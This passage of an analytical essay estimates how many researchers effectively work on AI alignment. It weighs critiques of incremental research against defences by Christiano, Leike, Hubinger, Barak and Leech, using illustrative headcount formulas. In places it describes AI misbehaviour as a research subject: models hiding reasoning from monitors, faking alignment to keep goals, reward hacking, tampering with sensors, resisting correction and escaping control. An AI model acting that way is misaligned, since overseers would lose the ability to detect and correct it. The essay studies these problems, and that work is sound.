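Wentworth also thinks AI companies select convenient theories. In his story, a chief executive named Sam wants to win the race to AGI but also needs a safety strategy. He consults two experts, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Paul's view can be stretched to mean that racing is sometimes good. Sam makes Paul's view the official one, and the version that spreads through the company is even more favorable to racing than what Paul believes. Wentworth says he chose the names "for no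 particular reason", but they plainly allude to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.

The third part of Wentworth's account is psychological. Carol is studying ELK when she realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody would notice anything wrong, so there would be no feedback to learn from. She wonders whether she could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, but within seconds she sees that she has no idea where to start and goes back to something easier. She may later say that the easier work is a useful step, or that it will help align near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problem. Wentworth thinks that most people in her position don't ask whether the easier work helps, because everyone around them acts as if it does.

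Finally, he blames recruitment. He believes most newcomers arrive through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The members are mostly ordinary science and engineering students, and he doesn't think they know enough to make progress on the hard problems. He thinks that takes someone at roughly the level of a postdoctoral physicist. In the comments he explained that he meant less physicists' raw intelligence than the range of applied mathematics they know, because progress often starts with noticing that a problem resembles one from another field. He recommended recruiting people at that level into a community mostly separate from the existing one, modeled on ILIAD, a theory conference where he had met researchers who seemed to be making progress.

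Wentworth's examples add to the disagreement about whom to count. Alice works on ELK, which Soares said assumes the difficulty away. Bob works on debate, and Nguyen and Barnett's list includes some debate work.

### Objections to Wentworth's account

Wentworth assumes that most researchers are working on easy and unimportant problems, and says he isn't trying to persuade anyone who disagrees. He refers readers to a series of his own posts and to Soares's survey for the arguments. His essay therefore offers little independent support for the main claim, and anyone who rejects Soares's reasoning can reject Wentworth's assumption too.

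The selection story doesn't establish the claim either, as Wentworth acknowledges. People who get results tend to stay in a field whether or not those results matter. If debate turns out to be the key to supervising superhuman systems, Alice and Bob would have behaved the same way, and the field would have gained by keeping Bob.

Researchers also have a good reason to choose problems they can make progress on. When LessWrong's users later reviewed the previous year's posts, one gave *The Field of AI Alignment* −4 points and argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation. The formula for effective headcount shows how that could be true. Suppose ELK has a relevance (r) of 1 and Alice's productivity on it is 0.02, while debate has r = 0.1 and Bob's productivity on it is 1. Bob then contributes five times as much as Alice. If debate's r is 0.001, however, Alice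 contributes twenty times as much as Bob. Whether Bob has chosen sensibly therefore depends on how relevant debate is, which is what Wentworth and his critics disagree about.

Leo Gao, in a comment the same reviewer cites, argued that most work in any field is bad, partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway. If so, a low proportion of useful research would be normal and not a sign of a problem specific to alignment. Wentworth replied that he was complaining about which work gets attention and imitators, and that in alignment the bad work gets both. But attention has also been a poor guide to quality in AI capabilities research, which advanced rapidly anyway. According to another reply in the exchange, many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and almost nobody noticed an important paper on how models improve with scale.

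The exchange also included a comparison between alignment critics and older researchers in language processing. Many of those researchers had insisted that neural networks picked up only the surface of language, so making the networks bigger was no progress towards real understanding. This became harder to maintain as the models improved. Alignment critics could be making the same mistake when they say that incremental work doesn't touch the core of the problem. The comparison is limited, though, because the language models' improvement was visible to everyone, and there is not yet any way to observe whether a method keeps a superintelligent system aligned.

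Wentworth said he didn't usually include interpretability in the research he was criticising, and that it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time as there seemed to be. He still thought 90% of it was bad. If the remaining tenth is worth counting, 10–20 of the 100–200 FTEs that the *Shallow Review* estimates for reverse engineering models would be effective researchers, about as many as some of the critics find in the whole field.

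Carol's story is hard to test. Wentworth says that people who flinch from a hard problem will always find an excuse, and another if someone argues them out of the first. On this account, a researcher with a good reason for working on something easier looks just like one who is rationalising. One of Carol's excuses, that near-term systems could help to align later ones, is a strategy that many people defend openly. Another commenter doubted that the flinch was common, because pointing out a new difficulty such as sensor tampering earns respect in the field.

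Some of the drift away from theory may have a simpler cause. A commenter on *PSA* recalled that people had once expected AGI to require a deep understanding of intelligence, which a theory of alignment could then build on. Instead, developers got there largely by scaling up models and trying things out, and theorists have found it hard to connect their work to the result. Someone else added that incremental research becomes more attractive as AI improves, because the problems of real systems come to resemble the long-term problems people were worried about. If so, a researcher could leave theory for experiments because experiments had become more relevant.

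The claims about recruits can be at least partly checked, and according to the −4 review, Wentworth got some of them wrong. The review mentions the technical background of participants in MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, but gives no figures. Other readers questioned whether physics was the right background. One thought the hard problems call for unusual creativity and a willingness to stay confused for years, and noted that Einstein took about ten years to go from his first inkling to a result.

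Theorists face the streetlight problem too. They can't easily tell whether abstract mathematics will ever help with a real AI system, so they could spend years on an elegant theory that proves useless, whereas Bob's experiments can at least fail in ways he notices. Even people at ILIAD were divided about the essay. One of the conference's organisers agreed that theoretical work was neglected and perhaps crucial, but called sweeping dismissals of mainstream research unfair and uninformed.

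Wentworth's critics accepted some of his points. The reviewer who gave −4 agreed that AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy. This doesn't show that their staff are wrong, because, as a commenter on *PSA* observed, they probably also have relevant information that outsiders lack. Another reviewer gave +4 and praised the ideas about streetlighting, recruitment and flinching, but thought Wentworth was too insistent on confronting the problem directly. That reviewer believed researchers with well-developed taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, much as Cotton-Barratt had hoped to do.

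A narrower argument avoids many of these disputes. Research on current models could be valuable, but so many people may already be doing it that the next researcher would add more by working on foundations. One theorist defended foundational work with this argument, which doesn't require everyone else's r to be zero. Even the commenter who counted a few hundred people in direct alignment work agreed that machine learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists undervalue foundations and indefinitely scalable methods. That commenter saw "a real chance" that the other methods will fail during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

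## The case that incremental work on current models counts

The commenter who counted a few hundred people in direct alignment work was apparently Paul Christiano. In the same discussion of *PSA*, someone defending ARC quotes an essay about "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built with familiar techniques, and calls it "me from 10 years ago". *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) attributes that essay to Christiano and dates it to November 2016. The comment about the few hundred people defends ARC in much the same terms. If Christiano wrote it, the head of the first organisation on Nguyen and Barnett's list thinks the list is far too short.

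Christiano has worked on both kinds of research. In *Paul Christiano*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) introduces him as the head of ARC, who earlier led alignment at OpenAI and helped invent RLHF there. His estimate of a few hundred people includes those working on scalable oversight, interpretability, red-teaming and how training generalises, for example whether a model that learns to be honest in one setting will be honest in others. He expects many of the techniques and lessons to stay important as AI grows more powerful. He doesn't break the number down, but it is plausible, because the *Shallow Review*'s estimates for reverse engineering models and testing them for scheming already add up to 130–260 FTEs, if nobody is counted in both.

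He agrees with the critics that far more effort has gone into incremental improvements than into indefinitely scalable methods. This is partly because people increasingly hope to align slightly superhuman systems and then go on "building the plane as we fly it". But he thinks it stretches the definition to say that incremental work isn't alignment work. He says he has spent a lot of time on the standard arguments for dismissing it and finds them unpersuasive. He doesn't go through them one by one, so his reply rests mostly on his judgment as someone who knows both sides well.

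Christiano concedes a lot to foundational research, since he also allows that incremental methods may "just never work particularly well". He has since become more worried. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. By November he was telling Patel that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%.

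Incremental work could still deserve a high relevance weight, because the weight is relative to work aimed directly at the problem, which may not achieve much either. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

### Methods that carry over to stronger models

Incremental work could prevent a catastrophe most directly if its methods keep working on stronger models. Suppose the chatbot team finds a way to train a model on questions its raters can check so that it also answers honestly when they can't. Another team could then use the same method on a much stronger model. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects this sort of benefit from better graders and from fixes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. He expects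 it to last only for the next few generations of models.

The recipe has to keep working through a series of steps, with repairs in between, rather than through a single leap. Without repairs, a recipe with a 90% chance of working through each step has a 59% chance of working through five. Repairs improve those odds, but only if somebody notices that the recipe has stopped working.

That is the weak point, because noticing depends on people being able to read what a model does. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read a model's outputs when they make training data, look for bad behaviour and measure progress. Once they can't follow the outputs, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His team spent much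 of 2025 trying to supervise difficult tasks with no clear right answer, and made little progress.

His colleague Evan Hubinger made a similar point in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers current models pretty well aligned. But the misaligned ones that researchers had caught so far wrote out their bad reasoning in plain words, so catching them is little evidence about whether researchers could catch a model that conceals it. Models' reasoning may also be getting harder to read. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Mowshowitz already complained that OpenAI's Astra model lacked "monitorability".

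Even methods that transfer well could leave a lot of risk. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, Rohan Subramani (2026) thinks it about 90% likely that current AIs try to do what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, he thinks it 80% likely that this will last through the early superintelligences, for a joint probability of 72%. Even in that case, he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment above 10%, because of what such systems might do on the remaining inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed, and thought most of the risk came from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals. If Subramani is right, making a model's ordinary behaviour a little nicer has a low r, and looking for its rare catastrophic failures has a much higher one.

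### Aligned models that help align their successors

Current alignment methods could also matter even if they would not work on a superintelligence. In *Why I support prosaic alignment*, Halberstadt (2026) doesn't expect them to transfer to an AI that has rapidly improved itself, but still considers them one of the most important things to work on. He expects that if humanity survives without a pause, it will be because someone asked a descendant of today's models to solve alignment and it did a decent job. Today's methods would then only have to keep that descendant safe and trustworthy enough to use. He points out that AI aligned only with these methods has already proved the Riemann hypothesis without causing too much harm, so it may be enough for them to work for "a couple of generations further".

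Leike has the same plan. He says people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. They don't have to align superintelligence directly, which may be extremely difficult. He argues that if humans could eventually solve that problem, so could such a model, and that people could still understand its work because alignment research is their own field.

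This plan works only if people can tell good alignment research from bad. The Riemann hypothesis is an encouraging but partly misleading example, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line, while nobody can check in that way whether an alignment method will work on a system that doesn't exist yet. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests automating experimental research first and using it to test ways of evaluating other kinds of research, but this helps only to the extent that the experiments resemble the case people care about.

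A reader of Leike's post argued that the checking could fail if copies of one model, or a few closely related models, do most of the research, because they may all make the same subtle misjudgment. This could happen at any point in the work, since even writing code for an experiment involves dozens of small decisions about what to plot and which patterns deserve a closer look. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Having models replicate the most interesting results many times, as Leike suggests, wouldn't expose an error that every copy makes.

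The plan also takes time. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a version in which safety-minded companies stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead over less careful rivals, perhaps two or six months, for alignment research. Even a period that short might matter a lot. In his statement, Christiano says he thinks that within six months of fully automating AI research, companies could make more algorithmic progress than they have in nearly a decade. At that pace, models that are good enough to help but still weak enough to check might be around for only a few weeks.

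Hubinger calls this "a very good plan" but doesn't think it excuses people from working on the hard parts. People may need to solve some of those parts just to align the automated researcher. And if nobody has done that kind of research, nobody will know what to ask the model for or be able to tell it how well it is doing. So under this plan, incremental work has a large r, and the foundational work that critics want also becomes more valuable.

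### Models built to misbehave

Christiano writes that if someone asked him for the best way to work on alignment, he might suggest developing model organisms. He finds it very plausible that better measurement and scientific understanding, which Nguyen and Barnett mostly left off their list, are "most of the action".

Researchers who deliberately give a model a bad goal know what there is to find, which they may not know in a real system. They can hide the goal from a second team, see which tools uncover it, try to train it away and then check whether it is really gone. Hubinger wants to do this next for training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. He fears that such training rewards gathering resources and influence, and that a model which learns to pursue long-term goals will pretend to be aligned to keep them. Companies hadn't yet done much of this training when he wrote,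 so a model organism would let people study the problem early.

For this to prevent a catastrophe, the artificial cases have to resemble the natural ones closely enough. Researchers build model organisms whose misalignment they can evaluate, but the natural case they worry about most is one they can't evaluate. Hubinger himself notes that a weak model that misbehaves tends to act like an AI from fiction, with blackmail and other melodrama. A stronger model could act on its best guess about how a real misaligned superintelligence would behave, which would be much subtler. Tools that catch the weak model's misbehavior might miss the stronger model's completely.

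He adds that the experiments are worth doing even if they teach no direct lesson about the hard problems, because they can show the rest of the world that those problems are real. A reader of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* replied that a good experiment must also be able to show that the problems are not real. This correction matters for the headcount because if model organisms only produced alarming demonstrations, their r would come almost entirely from persuasion.

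### Which systems someone has to align

Nguyen and Barnett's list looks much more reasonable if the goal is a method that scales indefinitely than if aligning the earliest superintelligent systems is enough. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a 2026 LessWrong post, similarly distinguishes "local" from "asymptotic" alignment. It mainly argues that making Anthropic's Claude friendly is a different kind of progress from making a superintelligence safe to build. But aligning the earliest superintelligent systems falls somewhere between the two, and it is what most defenders of incremental work hope to achieve.

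Suppose 30 people work on indefinitely scalable methods and 300 do research on current models, all equally productive. Give the 30 an r of 1. For the 300, r might be 0.02 if only an indefinitely scalable method will do, and 0.4 if aligning the first superintelligent systems is enough. Someone who isn't sure which is true can average the two:

r = p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 0.02

Here p is the probability that aligning the first systems is enough.

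| p | r for the group of 300 | Their contribution | Effective headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 6 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 0.058 | 17 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 63 | 93 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 120 | 150 |

The weights are invented, and the average assumes that an hour of theory is worth the same in both cases. Still, the table shows that leaving out the 300 is hard to justify. A critic who is 90% sure that only an indefinitely scalable method will work should still count them as 17 researchers, more than half as many as the theorists. To count them as close to zero, the critic must also believe that work on current models would barely help with the first superintelligent systems.

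The probability p depends mainly on how much the first systems can get done before someone builds something far more capable. A fast intelligence explosion would leave them less time, although they would also work faster. p also depends on restraint, since the company that owns an aligned system may prefer to use it to build a stronger one.

People who want an indefinitely scalable method don't all want the same result from it. A commenter on *PSA* observed that ARC's intended techniques don't require a model to have aligned goals, only to follow its specification. A model that secretly wanted to fill the world with paperclips would be acceptable as long as it never acted on that desire. Nguyen and Barnett's description of alignment includes both following human instructions and sharing human values, which could be very different goals.

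### Why debate and not other methods

The commenter who distinguished these two goals also objected that debate was included while similar work elsewhere was left out. Debate only supplies a reward, and as the commenter pointed out, a good reward isn't enough for alignment without a further technique or doubtful assumptions. With debate, as with RLHF, a model can learn to earn the reward without acquiring the aims its developers intended.

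If Nguyen and Barnett count debate because its researchers are trying to supervise superhuman systems, they would also have to count scalable oversight at Anthropic and OpenAI. If they count only methods that scale indefinitely, they would have to drop debate, leaving only agent foundations in Google DeepMind's entry. Either rule is defensible, but neither gives the list they made. They thought the exact line mattered little to their main point, but it greatly affects the headcount because most of the people are on the company teams.

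Another commenter made the same complaint about interpretability, and suspected that any contact with frontier models was enough to disqualify someone. This commenter thought that people who make a company's released models more honest are learning what scalable oversight looks like in practice, but regretted that they don't publish it. Someone replied that deciding which instruction to add to a system prompt, the standing text that tells a model how to behave, isn't meaningful work on the final problem. Both could be right, since the same companies, and perhaps the same teams, do both kinds of work. A fair count would therefore have to assess each project separately. Secrecy also lowers r, since a lesson that stays inside one company can help with the first superintelligence only if that company builds it.

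### Whether alignment is improving fast enough

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, says in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable. He sees this on several measures, including how well models comply with their specifications, but says the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes. Models are still dishonest at times, they still hack their rewards and give way to adversarial inputs, and they fall far short of the reliability that high-stakes uses require.

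Models can become more aligned while the situation becomes more dangerous. Suppose a model fails badly in 1% of its tasks and its successor in only 0.3%. If people trust the successor with tasks where a failure does ten times as much harm, the expected harm per task triples.

Barak considers it perhaps the most important good news in AI safety so far that alignment kept improving after models had arguably outgrown reliable human supervision. He attributes this partly to the absence of much scheming or collusion, which lets developers use models to monitor other models. His optimism is most vulnerable on this point, because measurements of alignment capture only the misalignment that someone detects. If models began to scheme, he says, even measuring their alignment would become hard, because they already understand their own situation quite well.

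He wants ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience, and expects this to take many rounds of experiments. He doesn't think one clever idea would be enough, and he rejects the claim that current alignment is already good enough to hand the problem to AI researchers. In his view, the people running the experiments are doing the central work. Someone waiting for a theoretical breakthrough would give more weight to theory than to these experiments.

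In January, Leike wrote that he had never been so optimistic about alignment. In early 2025 he had been nervous about the deception he saw in models trained heavily by trial and error, but by the end of that year simple interventions had greatly reduced it. He still called aligning superhuman AI an unsolved problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sounded more worried in September. According to Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Pachocki regards alignment as the core problem of AI research, expects AI to begin improving itself within a few years, and thinks nobody is prepared for the consequences.

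These people work for companies that sell AI, which gives them a reason to say that their teams' work matters, but less reason to say that it is falling behind. None of them claims that good behaviour in current products has solved the problem, and Barak and Leike both say it hasn't, even as they defend experiments on current models. So the critics are wrong if they think people inside the companies work on current models because they haven't noticed the harder problem.

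### When the first failure is final

The critics' main answer is still that nobody can use trial and error on a superintelligence. A reader of Hubinger's post disputed this. When a bridge falls, engineers build the next one differently, and when a chatbot starts praising Hitler, its developers learn what to avoid. The reader thought this would continue because models are very expensive to train, improve slowly during training, and have progressed very smoothly from one to the next, so no single new model will be able to overpower everyone.

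Another participant answered that the curve is smooth but exponential, so the gap between each model and the next keeps widening. Someone then asked what the units were, since taking the logarithm of an exponential curve gives a straight line. They proposed measuring the gap by how often a new model's answer beats its predecessor's, and had the impression that progress per release on this measure had been steady or even slowing. But this measure is a poor guide to danger, because a model could win the usual share of comparisons and still be the first able to escape its developers' control.

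That possibility is why another commenter said it is no use testing a clever method on AIs that are "too stupid to kill us" if the method fails. A weak model may behave well because it has nothing to gain by rebelling, and a strong model with the same training might behave differently.

Hubinger accepts much of this. He expects that developers will at some point have to get a training run right without being able to check whether it worked, which he calls "one-shotting" alignment. He proposes doing the trial and error earlier. Researchers would try the whole training procedure on model organisms first, and study how models generalise until they can predict the outcome. They could then fail many times before the run that has to succeed. This is a good reply to the claim that experiments on weaker systems are useless, but it works only if the earlier failures resemble the one researchers are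 trying to prevent.

The discussion under *PSA* cites the first nuclear reactor as a useful precedent. Before it started up, physicists knew about the reproduction factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. They knew that the reaction would grow exponentially once this factor passed 1, and they had invented control rods. They couldn't calculate the factor from first principles, partly because it depended on traces of impurities, so they measured it in smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction. These experiments were safe, and the results carried over to the dangerous case, because the physicists knew from theory what to measure and where the danger began.

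Alignment researchers can experiment on current models, as the physicists did on small piles, but they have no equivalent of the reproduction factor. They lack a theory of which measurement on a current model would show that a stronger one is about to become uncontrollable. That is an argument for more foundational work, as the critics say, but also for the experiments, since the physicists' theory would not have been enough without measurements. Another participant in the discussion defended the experiments on the bleaker grounds that people can delay superintelligence for only so long, so learning what they can from weaker systems may be their only realistic option.

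## The case that academic and industrial work under other names counts

Almost everyone counted so far describes their work as AI safety, but other research might help prevent a catastrophe even if the people doing it have never thought about one. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech (2020) argued that universities do so much of this research that it could matter about as much as all the work of the dedicated safety organisations. Leech was a PhD student at the time and is a co-founder of Arb, the consultancy behind the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*.

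Leech was responding to low estimates of the field's size. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on making AI safe. A tally of spending from 2018 came to $9.09 million, but it left out work on verification, auditing or transparency done for other reasons. Leech thought such omissions made the field look more neglected than it was.

### How research on other problems might help

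The argument relies on two overlaps. First, some research that makes AI more capable also makes existing systems safer. For example, an image classifier that random noise can reliably break is both unsafe and bad at its job, so making it robust improves both safety and capability. Second, some research that makes existing systems safer may also help align much more advanced ones. Leech's most obvious example was transparency research, which helps people see what a model has learned. Academics were already doing a lot of it for their own reasons, and 6 of the 11 alignment proposals in a summary by Evan Hubinger depended on it.

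The argument requires only that some of the work on current systems carries over. Leech also gave a weaker version, in which the work only has to help somehow, perhaps by drawing people into the field or convincing sceptics that there is a problem.

He gave nine examples of useful mainstream research. One was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from their behavior and gives alignment researchers a limited but fruitful model of how an AI could learn human values. Another was adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it. He also pointed to Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which was working on many of the relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment.

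Lists of safety research can easily miss this work. In the discussion of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a collection of papers on the safety of transformative AI, a reader who had co-written a paper on provable robustness asked why the database included it but not two similar papers. One of the missing papers was on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer to guarantee that small changes to the image won't alter the result. The reply was that the database was biased towards safety organisations. Papers on nearly the same technical problem could therefore be included or left out depending on who wrote them.

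### From 90,000 academics to 170

Leech began with a rough estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. He then broke down the share of their work that is relevant to long-term safety, SR:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of academic AI work that is on capabilities.
- CS is the share of that capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems.
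- S is the share of academic AI work that is on short-term safety in its own right.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety, meaning the alignment of AGI.

Multiplying SR by the number of academics gives the number doing relevant work. Leech then assumed that their work is 80% less effective per unit than work aimed explicitly at AGI. He meant this discount to be harsh, and he made the estimate even more conservative by leaving out industry, other academic fields, and universities' advantages in senior supervisors, influence and government funding. To avoid double counting, he included university groups dedicated to AGI safety only with the safety organisations.

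Leech put his own guesses for the four shares in a spreadsheet and warned against trusting the average results. To illustrate the calculation with made-up shares, suppose there are 90,000 academics, with C = 0.85, CS = 0.05, S = 0.05 and SL = 0.1. Then 76,500 of them work on capabilities, and 5% of those, or 3,825, do something that also helps with short-term safety. Another 4,500 work on short-term safety directly, making 8,325 in total. A tenth of these, about 830, do work that overlaps with long-term safety. After the 80% discount, they are equivalent to about 170 dedicated researchers.

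On these numbers it takes about 540 academics to match one dedicated researcher. Academia contributes a lot only because it is so big, and a small change in the assumptions can therefore remove most of its contribution. SL matters most, because it multiplies everything else:

SR = SL × (C × CS + S)

If SL is ten times smaller, so is the answer:

| SL | Academics doing relevant work | Equivalent in dedicated researchers |
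|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 83 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 416 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 833 | 167 |
| 0.3 | 2,498 | 500 |

SL is also the hardest of the four to estimate. Someone could get rough values for C and S by reading a sample of abstracts, but estimating SL requires knowing what will help align a system that nobody has built. Leech acknowledged that if short-term and long-term safety are separate problems, the relevance of mainstream work could be close to zero.

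People's views on SL should be consistent with their views on incremental work. Someone who gives a high relevance weight to experiments on current models at Anthropic needs a reason to give a much lower one to similar experiments at a university. They might argue that academics use weaker models or choose less relevant questions. Critics who expect almost nothing learned from current models to carry over should set SL near zero.

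### Shlegeris's larger discount

Buck Shlegeris, who later co-founded Redwood Research, replied that he saw about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the two groups' relative contributions, but thought it more likely that the discount should be larger. He argued that alignment probably requires "really focused attention", and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with some of the core problems. He suggested comparing the total value of what each group had produced, and guessed that the dedicated community had done about 70% of the "value-weighted work".

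Shlegeris didn't say what discount this implied, but in the illustrative example it is about 95%. If 100 dedicated researchers do 70% of the work, the other 30% equals the work of about 43 dedicated researchers (100 × 30/70). If 830 academics do that 30%, each does about 0.05 times as much work as a dedicated researcher.

Raising the discount from 80% to 95% cuts the academics' contribution to about a quarter. Keeping the 80% discount and lowering SL from 0.1 to about 0.026 would also give 43. Shlegeris's estimate is therefore consistent with either fewer academics doing relevant work than in the example or each of them contributing less. Either way, 43 is a large addition to a field of 100, and most lists would leave these people out.

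Shlegeris also thought Leech's evidence supported the opposite conclusion. Leech had found nine academic contributions from two decades, but had named two from the safety community in 2019 alone that he considered more significant. One was the analysis of mesa-optimisers, which are AI systems that emerge from training with goals of their own. Leech replied that he had just happened across the nine, and that there were probably many more if even he could think of that many. Neither had a systematic sample, so the comparison only weakly supports the larger discount.

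### What mainstream research might miss

Research on formal methods, which prove that a program meets a specification, can be good and still miss the core problem. A commenter pointed out that somebody has to write the specification first, and nobody has a formal one for "doesn't manipulate us" or "is aligned". A university group could get much better at proving things about neural networks without getting any closer to stating what it ought to prove. The proofs might become very valuable once someone else had written the specification, which is a reason to give this work a low relevance weight for now rather than a permanent zero.

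Motives may matter even when the topic is right. Another commenter thought that not knowing AI could pose an existential risk might reduce the value of someone's work on an agent foundations problem by as little as 10% or as much as 98%. A researcher who doesn't have the long-term problem in mind may choose the version that is easiest to publish, and stop when the paper is accepted. Leech himself raised a similar worry, suggesting that the gap between average academic research and targeted research might be like the gap between the average charity and the most effective ones.

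Academics dispute how much publishing distorts their work. *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that writing papers forces researchers to be concrete and gets them useful feedback, and that universities provide mentors. A reply objects that the pressure to publish steers academics away from the core difficulties. This resembles Wentworth's complaint about streetlighting, or working on easy problems instead of the core ones, except that these academics may not even know the core problems exist.

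Adding up headcounts can also hide a gap. The oversight methods debate and amplification are substitutes, so the field can manage if one is neglected. But robustness and alignment are complements, and a commenter thought people would probably need to solve both. A model that resists every hostile input could still have the wrong goals. If thousands of people work on robustness and hardly anyone works on goals, the total effective headcount will overstate how well the field is covering both problems.

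Nearly half of the relevant academics in the illustrative example are capabilities researchers whose work happens to help with safety. One commenter thought the net effect of such work was usually neutral or in favour of capabilities, whereas almost all dedicated safety research favoured safety. Leech's formula includes the benefit to safety but not the acceleration of capabilities. If the harm from that acceleration outweighs the benefit, some of the 170 should count as negative.

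Even transparency, Leech's clearest case, may be weaker than it looks. Dan Elton, who was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics, replied that over 90% of explainability research had very little value for understanding how models work. Most of it explains a decision after the fact to increase users' trust, often with attractive pictures and without testing whether that trust is deserved. Elton cited work by Adebayo and colleagues showing that the most popular methods were useless for understanding a model's mechanisms, and work by Hase and colleagues showing that popular methods did little to help people predict a model's behavior. Leech agreed that confusing trust with trustworthiness was harmful and said he tended to ignore explainability research.

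If Elton is right, a count based on explainability papers would be at least ten times too high. His estimate predates much of the recent growth in interpretability, so the proportion may have changed. Mainstream researchers found many of these faults themselves. Some of the field's most cited work on monitoring AI tests whether saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, reflect what a model has learned.

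### Spillovers in every cause

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed with Leech's central point but noted that most causes get some help from people working on something else. He argued that someone choosing between causes should therefore move AI safety down the list only if it gets more of this help than the alternatives. Another commenter said it would be odd to cite the many academics who study animals as evidence that animal welfare isn't neglected, even though some of their findings bear on which animals are sentient.

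This objection is about how to rank causes. It doesn't affect the number of people effectively working on alignment, which could be 270 instead of 100 even if animal welfare had received a similar boost. Leech replied that the absolute number matters for planning too, because safety researchers need to know whether "a giant wave of thousands of smart people" is coming. He also didn't think his estimate changed the case for working on AI safety, since the field would still be tiny compared with capabilities work.

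Another commenter proposed separating research that develops the wider field from research on alignment itself. On this view, mainstream machine learning research could deserve substantial credit for the tools it has given alignment researchers so far. But as the field grows it branches out, and a smaller share of new work is close to any problem that isn't one of its main concerns. The next thousand academics could therefore add very little to alignment unless it becomes one of those concerns. The growth in safety papers at the big conferences suggests that this has started to happen.

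### Companies with ordinary problems

Leech had excluded industry partly because it published only about a tenth as many AI papers as academia. Elton thought this missed a lot. His own team had to build extra models to detect unusual scans and to check that each image showed the right body part in the right orientation. He expected every major company deploying machine learning to have similar robustness problems and strong commercial reasons to fix them.

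Relevance varies a lot even within Elton's example. Checking that a scan is the right way up will probably never help align a superintelligence, but a general method for recognising when a model is facing something unfamiliar might, especially if Subramani is right that much of the danger comes from rare inputs on which a mostly aligned model goes wrong.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gave an example in which a company would have to work on alignment. A house-cleaning robot told only to minimise dust might throw away dusty valuables, or tear open a sofa to get at the dust inside. Nobody would want to sell such a robot until its designers had a better way of giving it goals. Leech warned that such work by companies could backfire if they learned to align weak systems only weakly, and used what they learned to build more capable ones.

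Counting papers has become an even worse way to measure industrial work because, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began around 2022 to restrict what their staff could publish. The *Shallow Review* counted more than 500 FTEs in iterative alignment, which it describes as leaderless and "unselfconscious". With Leech's 80% discount, 500 such people would count as 100 dedicated researchers. But he applied the discount only to people who had already passed the test of relevance, and many of these 500 might fail it.

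### What Leech conceded and what later reviews found

After reading the comments, Leech concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". He accepted that industry would play a larger role in safety than academia, and that it would be better to weight people by the value of their work than to count them. He said his model could become extremely useful if someone replaced the headcount with any measure of productivity on the real problem.

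Without the numbers, the argument shows only that some mainstream research helps, which few people would deny. It does not show that academia contributes about as much as the dedicated organisations do.

Leech also said that when he tried to count the dedicated field from the bottom up, many organisations one would expect to be reducing existential risk from AGI were not doing much of it. This would make academia's share larger. If only 30 of the 100 dedicated researchers get full weight and the rest get none, even the 17 from the low estimate would be more than a third of the total.

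Leech later looked for the missing academic work when his team searched conference papers for the 2024 edition of the *Shallow Review*. He reported that they had found some academic research that he thought LessWrong's readers underappreciated, "but less than I hoped". However, a search for alignment papers might well miss the people he had written about in 2020. The 2025 edition could not have settled the matter, because it defines AI safety as technical work "intended" to prevent future systems from having large unintended harmful effects.

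Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed a much broader range of research. They searched two academic databases in November 2023, added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones, and selected 383 from nearly 2,800 candidates. They sorted these into eight groups by the type of risk each paper addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that do badly because some of their training data is mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and contained the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

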